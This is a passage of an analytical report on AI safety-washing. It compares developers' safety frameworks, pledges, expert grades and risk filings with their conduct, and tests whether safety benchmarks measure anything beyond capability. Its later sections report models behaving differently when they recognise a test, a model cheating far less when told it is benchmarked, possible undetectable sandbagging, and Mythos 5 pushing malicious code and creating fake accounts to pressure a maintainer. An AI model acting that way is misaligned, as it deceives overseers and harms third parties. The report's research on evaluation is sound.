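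There is also no sign yet that the threat of fines has led companies to weaken their commitments faster. Before SB 53 took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's commitment to pause weakened both silently and openly. In the first version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it wrote that if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework could approve temporary measures instead. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account that identified this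 change.

Version 2.2 kept a narrower promise. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed Anthropic's stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause training until the company met that standard. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay development "as needed" in certain circumstances. One such circumstance is that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

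This time Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping commitments that applied regardless of what its competitors did. It wrote that it wanted its promises to be "difficult but still achievable". Zhu codes the change as announced, and Stelling and colleagues also contrast it with revisions that companies didn't explain.

The 2026 change shows why weakening a commitment differs from safety-washing. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause on its own, keeping the old promise would have been more misleading than deleting it. But the deletion also removed a standard that outsiders could have used to judge Anthropic's conduct, just as the disappearance of companies' 2020 emissions targets did. A gap score calculated from the new version would compare Anthropic's conduct with a weaker commitment, and could improve for that reason alone.

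Anthropic was less open about other parts of the same revision. It dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and didn't mention this in its account of the revision. Meta relaxed a promise in April 2026 and said so plainly. Its changelog records a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reached its "high" risk level.

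### How reliable are these scores?

Zhu's results depend heavily on language models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 helped code the 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest, then had the same model repeat the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes.

The repeat runs agreed well on whether a change was material (Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.92), but less well on whether a company had announced it, partly announced it or stayed silent (0.76 to 0.80). The runs also used "partly announced" much more often than Zhu had. Zhu therefore re-examined every disputed commitment, compared the results with another blind coding, and changed many codes from "silent" to "partly announced".

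These corrections lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The finding that companies don't clearly announce most changes is therefore fairly robust. The share they don't mention at all is much less certain, because it depends on how generously the coder interprets a phrase such as "refined processes".

Zhu also had two other Claude models code a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on announcements had an alpha of about 0.6. This is below the usual minimum of 0.67 but well above the 0.17 for the labels behind the Cheap Talk Index. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the two models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's.

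No other person coded the changes. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputes, so the checks mainly show that Claude models can apply Zhu's rules consistently. Of the 392 changes behind the headline rates, 165 came from Anthropic's two revisions. There is no evidence that Claude treated Anthropic, its developer, leniently, but repeating the coding with other developers' models would be an easy check. Brackin did this for privacy policies, and Zhu has published the documents, codes and instructions needed to do it here.

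Another study suggests that models may not score AI safety documents as experts do. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, April 2026) presents a method for comparing such documents, most of them from governments. A model summarises what two documents contain on each of 15 subjects, such as security or data quality, and rates their similarity from 0 to 5. The team, at the Japan AI Safety Institute, tested five models and asked three AI safety researchers to rate two of the document pairs.

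On average, the models' ratings differed from each expert's by between 1 and 2 points, which is a large error on this scale. From the experts' published ratings, we calculate that a program that always answered "2" would have been off by only about 1.1 points. The experts mostly agreed, but they sometimes disagreed sharply. For one pair of documents, they rated the similarity on security at 0, 2 and 3.

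Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because their instructions had no worked examples or detailed guide to what each rating meant. The models were also much weaker than the best ones available now. Zhu used a stronger model and gave it detailed rules, which may explain the better agreement, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Similarity ratings also don't measure quality, since vagueness can make two documents almost identical.

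### What vagueness means in a safety framework

In a climate report, vagueness is suspicious partly because the company could usually have been specific. Halden Cement knows how much its kilns emit and can state how much it plans to cut. An AI developer may have better reasons to leave things out. A full description of how it protects its models could help someone steal them, and details of how a model was tested on biological weapons could help someone build one.

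The science is also less settled. Engineers know roughly how much carbon dioxide a new kiln will save, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI system will stay under human control. The median score for safeguards against losing control was only 6%, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect reasonable uncertainty. A company that promised a particular safeguard today might have to choose next year between breaking its promise and using a worse method. Microsoft similarly says it describes its thresholds in words instead of numbers because understanding of these risks is still developing.

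However, a company can state its procedures, its deadlines and who makes the decisions without solving a scientific problem or revealing a secret. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. G42 names the members of the board that governs its framework and promises an annual external audit.

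On governance, a framework that combined the best existing answers would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. On analysing risks, the combined framework would score only 39%, and the median company scored 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt known governance practices, while better methods for analysing risks may not exist yet. Some of the governance gap may also arise because a smaller company with less dangerous models can promise an audit more easily than a leading developer can.

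Some vagueness has no obvious scientific or security reason. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that might review its decisions, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The same revision made the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific, although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The old version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while the new one refers only to "historical rates", so readers no longer know which years the company will use for comparison.

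A specific commitment can also be undemanding. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI then replaced the number with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, including a "margin of security". The new wording is vaguer, and Zhu counts the change as a weakening. But a program that rewarded specificity would have given the old criterion a top score, even though it allowed a model to lie in almost half of its answers.

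## Comparing AI developers' statements with conduct and incidents

Researchers and campaigners have examined whether AI developers do what they say by checking individual promises, asking experts to grade whole companies, and comparing companies' risk warnings with later harms. Much of their evidence about conduct comes from the companies themselves.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and studying risks to society. Apple signed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

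Most of the commitments were too broad to mark as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators worded like the original text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for the first indicator, which required a company to publicly identify a trust and safety team and indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

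The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

A company that scores zero on an indicator may have done nothing, or it may have acted without publishing any evidence. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies run a programme to catch employees who might steal a model, but only one mentions it in public. The other 15 would score zero, even though 11 of them had kept their promise. In the actual study, only Anthropic got this point.

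The commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had the lowest average score, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A plausible explanation is that companies kept their protections secret for security reasons. Their promise to protect the weights also didn't require them to publish how they did it. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

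Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for low scores on other commitments. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying rewards. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the most likely explanation for most of them is that they had no suitable scheme.

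A point doesn't always mean much either. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks on the four indicators, out of 30, for watermarking such content. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps.

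Vague promises were also hard to score consistently. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. By our calculation, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.5, because about half of the final scores were 1. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check the doubtful scores.

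The scores can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but a company would do that anyway to attract customers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. As in the climate studies, company size may explain some of the difference, because the members include some of the world's largest technology companies.

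### Disputes over single promises

Some promises are precise enough to check individually. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, the test of lying under pressure. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, reported a rate of 71.9% for a coding model that the company still released.

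xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding and didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training taught the model to answer any question that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, points out that the framework made no exception for coding models. When xAI (2025) revised the framework in December, it repeated the threshold and still made no exception. On a plain reading, xAI broke its own rule. Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk with a coding agent, which takes actions on a computer, than with a chatbot. Gallagher wrote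 this for The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

The breach is much weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks about the mammoths in a neutral setting, and counts the answer to the tourist as a lie if it contradicts the neutral one. A model that says yes to the tourist may simply be following its instructions to promote the zoo. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has little to do with the most serious risk, a model that behaves honestly during tests because it is hiding its own goals. A company could therefore break this promise without creating much danger, or keep it and still release a dangerous model.

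Outsiders could detect the breach only because xAI published the number. The company had also promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It didn't say whether the coding model met that condition, so outsiders can't tell whether the company broke that promise too.

Google's case concerns missing evidence of safety evaluations. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model longer to reason. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the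 evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, so users had a week's access to a model whose evaluation Google hadn't published. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Google broke its promise. The passage Gallagher quotes is about carrying out evaluations, so Google may have complied if it did the extra ones before the launch. As with a zero in the White House study, the public can't distinguish an unpublished evaluation from one that never happened.

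OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the company had promised. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a question before a model's release.

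Sometimes it isn't clear which document contains a developer's commitments. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. The compliance framework defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. A researcher who checked only that framework would find fewer commitments to compare with Anthropic's conduct.

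These disputes can show that a company broke a particular promise, but not how often companies break them, because campaigners look for violations and have no reason to publicise promises that companies keep. To calculate a rate, researchers would have to list every commitment in a framework, as Zhu did to measure silent revisions, and then look for evidence on each one. For many commitments, they probably couldn't determine whether the company had kept its promise.

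### Expert grades

Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit a list of promises, such as lawsuits, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside reviewers. These are the overall grades, with those for three of the six areas:

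| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | D− |
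| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F |

The numbers use the American scale, on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. Small differences can change the letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02.

Each reviewer grades the areas that match their expertise and decides how much each indicator counts, since the institute sets no weights. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each area, then averages the six areas to get the overall grade. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each area equally, each of the ten for information sharing would count for 1/60 of the overall grade and each of the four for governance would count for 1/24. But one reviewer might base a grade for current harms mostly on safety benchmarks, while another bases it mostly on lawsuits.

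This freedom lets experts use their judgement, but it can also make the grades inconsistent. For example, several of the companies now seek military contracts, yet the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

### How much the grades reward disclosure

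In two of the six areas, a company's grade depends mainly on what it publishes or signs. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models, signing the EU's Code of Practice and answering the institute's own survey. Under safety frameworks, reviewers grade the published documents using criteria from SaferAI. These two areas make up a third of the overall grade.

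Removing them wouldn't change the order at the top. If we convert the letter grades for the other four areas back into numbers and average them, Anthropic still leads, with about 2.3, followed by OpenAI with 1.9, Google DeepMind with 1.75 and Meta with 0.8.

However, disclosure affects those areas too, because reviewers can credit a company for testing its models only if it describes the tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Using the overall grade to measure performance would therefore have the same problem as using ESG ratings, since both can improve when a company merely discloses more.

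The grades for current harms are more suitable, because they cover how models perform on outside safety tests, how well safeguards work and what incidents have occurred. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but they did better on current harms than Meta, which has published one. xAI, which also has a framework, failed on current harms after reports that people had used its model Grok to create sexual images, including of minors.

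We calculate a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine companies between grades for frameworks and grades for current harms, so companies that did better on one tended to do better on the other. With only nine companies, though, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some reviewers may also have graded both areas, and a good impression of a company in one could have raised its grade in the other, like the rater effect in ESG ratings.

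### Does safety rhetoric outpace behaviour?

One of the institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The institute names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and says that their leaders' reassuring messages do not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice.

The evidence given to the reviewers is mostly about lobbying:

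- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill from 2024, and trade groups that represent Google opposed SB 53 and a similar bill in Illinois.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in 2023 for federal licensing of AI. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois bill. Its co-founder Greg Brockman also helped found a political group that campaigns against what it considers burdensome regulation, although OpenAI says that it doesn't directly fund such groups.
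- Elon Musk of xAI has warned that AI "could kill us all" and personally supported SB 1047, but xAI has taken no public position on most of the laws.

Lobbying is useful evidence because it costs money and a company's safety team doesn't write it. Hassabis's warnings do contrast with Google's politics, but these examples don't support the whole finding. Most of the quoted remarks are alarming rather than reassuring, and few are commitments. Someone can also believe that AI is dangerous and think that a particular bill is badly written. Altman made his two statements two years apart, so he may have changed his mind. None of this is evidence about how carefully the companies test their models. xAI's release of a model that failed the company's own honesty threshold would have been a better example of a commitment that didn't predict conduct.

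The reviewers' comments don't always match the evidence they received. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the evidence sheet lists OpenAI as having no public position on the bill. The sheet does describe a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align its rules with federal and global ones instead of adding its own, which a reviewer could reasonably interpret as opposition.

The institute also campaigns on the issues it asks reviewers to grade. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. To get an A for information sharing, a company has to advocate stronger safety standards, so one that opposes a law it sincerely considers harmful will lose marks. The panel includes the president of Encode, an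 organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

The superintelligence indicator probably had little effect. Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed the statement, and it still got a D for information sharing. But the grades measure agreement with the institute's policies as well as safety, and a researcher can't fully separate the two without the reviewers' individual scores.

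### Matching risk warnings to incidents

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to describe their material risks in filings with the SEC. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In 2023, 12% of companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk, and by 2025 the share was 72%, according to figures cited by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*

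Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these warnings cover the harms that AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, fraud and security vulnerabilities. The model's labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92).

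For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the last filings before the incident mentioned that type of risk, and whether the next regular filing did. They also counted a risk as disclosed afterwards if the company reported the incident itself. This gives four categories:

| | Company had warned of this type of risk before | Company had not |
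| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company disclosed it afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Company did not** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the method works. In the first, a 29-year-old student asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the challenges facing ageing adults, and it told him to die. Alphabet's January 2024 annual report had warned that its AI work could create risks related to "harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination" and several other problems. Alphabet repeated the warning in its next annual report, so the incident counts as covered. The only addition to the list was violations of people's rights to control the use of their name and image, which was unrelated to the incident.

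In the second incident, Google changed its search algorithms, and traffic to independent news outlets in Turkey fell by 60% to 80%. This threatened the outlets' income and press freedom. Alphabet hadn't warned of this type of harm beforehand and didn't mention it in its next report, so the incident counts as missed.

Across the whole sample, filings disclosed the type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws, false information and unreliable performance. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power.

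Chance doesn't explain the difference. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year and repeated the comparison. If the warnings had no connection with the kind of harm, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%, respectively.

The likely reason is that a crash or a data leak can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, whereas damage to public debate affects everyone a little and rarely gives one person grounds to sue. Company size may matter too, because an incident that injures a few workers may be financially trivial for a company as large as Amazon. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Under US law a company may have no duty to disclose such risks, so "missed" doesn't mean that it broke the law.

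The 2% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, filings missed 58% of social system harms instead of 98%. But under the broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to the whole information system, which seems too generous. The share of all incidents that filings missed falls less, from 50% to 42%.

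### Coverage is not sincerity

The incident study tests whether companies warn investors about the right kinds of harm, not whether they mean what they say about safety. Unlike a climate pledge or a safety framework, which usually makes a company look good, a risk warning makes it look vulnerable, and companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If Alphabet warns that its AI may produce harmful content and the AI later does, the warning was accurate, but readers still don't know how hard Alphabet tried to prevent the harm.

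A careless company that listed all 24 types of risk every year could get a perfect score and beat a careful company that left out a risk it considered financially unimportant. The study therefore can't identify safety-washing without another text, such as a framework in which the company promised to prevent the harm.

Many of the successful matches depend on very general warnings. When two language models reread 94 covered incidents, each classified the company's warning as fitting the harm in 89 cases. But one model classified 43 of these warnings as describing the harm only for AI in general or for a different system. Of the other 46, which it classified as specific, 26 came from Tesla, which warns of crashes involving its driver-assistance software. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents in the sample had a specific warning.

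Companies also rarely add to their warnings about a type of risk after a related incident. For 45% of covered incidents, the wording stayed the same, and for another 44% it changed without adding anything about that type of risk. In their filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of all matched incidents.

The study omits OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers only SEC-registered companies, and both were privately held. This is a serious gap because the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company.

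Companies listed in the United States must publish their material risks, so the comparison would become possible if OpenAI or Anthropic listed its shares there. It would still take time, because the method needs an annual report from before an incident and another filing from after it. Allmendinger and colleagues excluded 144 incidents because the companies involved hadn't yet filed their first annual report. Incidents from OpenAI's and Anthropic's years as private companies would be excluded for the same reason.

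### When every company gives the same warning

Warnings become less useful when companies issue them regardless of their own risk, as has already happened with cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that companies disclosing cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on such disclosures in 2011, companies began to make them whatever their exposure, and the link with later breaches weakened, according to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary of a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang.

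An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in security. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have weak security and a 30% chance of a breach, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. At first, 160 of the weak companies and 80 of the strong ones warn investors:

| | Companies that warn | Breach rate if they warn | Breach rate if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the guidance | 160 weak, 80 strong | 22% | 6% |
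| After the guidance | 190 weak, 720 strong | 10% | 8% |

Before the guidance, a company that warned of breaches had an expected breach rate more than three times as high as one that didn't. Since the guidance, a warning makes little difference to the expected rate, because nearly every company's lawyers have added one. Yet a study that matched breaches to earlier warnings would record an improvement, because the share of breaches that companies had warned about would rise from 52% to 93%.

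AI warnings may be going the same way. The share of incidents that filings did not cover fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this seems to reflect general concern about AI more than growing candour about companies' own experience. Companies mostly added the warnings at the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Of these, 27% were in the first three months of 2024, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company.

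A direct test would check whether companies that warn of a type of AI harm later cause more of it than companies that give no such warning. The incident study can't show this because it includes only companies with at least one recorded incident. Researchers would have to add companies that deployed similar systems without any recorded harm, including those that had warned investors about it.

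## Measuring safety-washing without an agreed outcome

Climate researchers can compare talk with emissions because emissions have a common unit, an accounting standard and yearly figures. The unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much it warms the planet over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The standard is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which defines the three scopes. The figures have flaws, but two people who disagree about Halden Cement's emissions can at least agree on what to count.

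AI safety has no agreed outcome to measure. No single unit covers both a chatbot's deceptive answers and a developer's failure to stop thieves from copying its model. There is also no standard for dividing responsibility for a failure between the developer and the customer who deployed the model. Developers release new models so often that last year's results may apply to a product few people still use.

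Without an agreed outcome, researchers need a proxy. The candidates are scores on safety benchmarks, incident counts, results of outside tests, spending or staffing on safety, and the share of promises a developer keeps. A good proxy would be valid, come from someone other than the developer, and be hard to improve without changing conduct.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In a 2024 paper that shares the title *Safetywashing* with Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined these into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models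 differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
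| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators included unambiguous questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

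A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions, which is good for its users. But researchers can't tell from the score whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, and they need to know that to study safety-washing. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models at random would have one too.

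In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order. Benchmarks of bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that this may reflect the many meanings of "bias" and "safety", and doesn't prove that the tests are badly made.

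They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the score is the same in both cases.

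Benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions, also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was the worst on one measure from R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges other agents' behaviour, because it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails can get as much credit on AgentHarm as one that refuses, so an incapable model can look safe. R-Judge's headline score can also mislead, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

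A developer that wants to look safe can choose the benchmark on which its model does best, and few readers could tell that the choice mattered. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were named after.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can also mislead because the model behaves differently in the test than in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, and polluted more on the road. A language model can similarly behave more carefully when it detects that a scenario looks artificial, even if no one programmed it to.

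OpenAI studies a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes, so counting remarks like "this looks like a test" could miss much of it.

Anthropic has looked for test awareness with tools that read a model's internal state. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43% of transcripts as ones in which awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, also recorded more signs that the model knew when it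 was being tested, according to excerpts published by Zvi Mowshowitz.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line, so its rate in real use may differ from 34%.

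Some of the developers' best results are difficult to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model its "most aligned" and described a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, while Astra never did. This could mean that Astra respects limits better or that it is better at recognising the test.

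OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious than the announcement. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes another passage in which OpenAI wrote that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A researcher who scored only the announcement would get a more flattering picture of Astra than one who scored the card.

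Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

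Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight, because the model may behave differently elsewhere.

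Developers and testers could estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal the test, and publishing both results. More realistic tests would also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes some that models could not reliably distinguish from real use, but it dates from April, before the release of Fable 5.2. AISI has also asked readers to interpret its sabotage tests cautiously, partly because models are becoming more aware of evaluation. Until testers can correct for this, comparisons of developers will favour those whose models are best at recognising tests.

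### Incidents, outside tests and budgets

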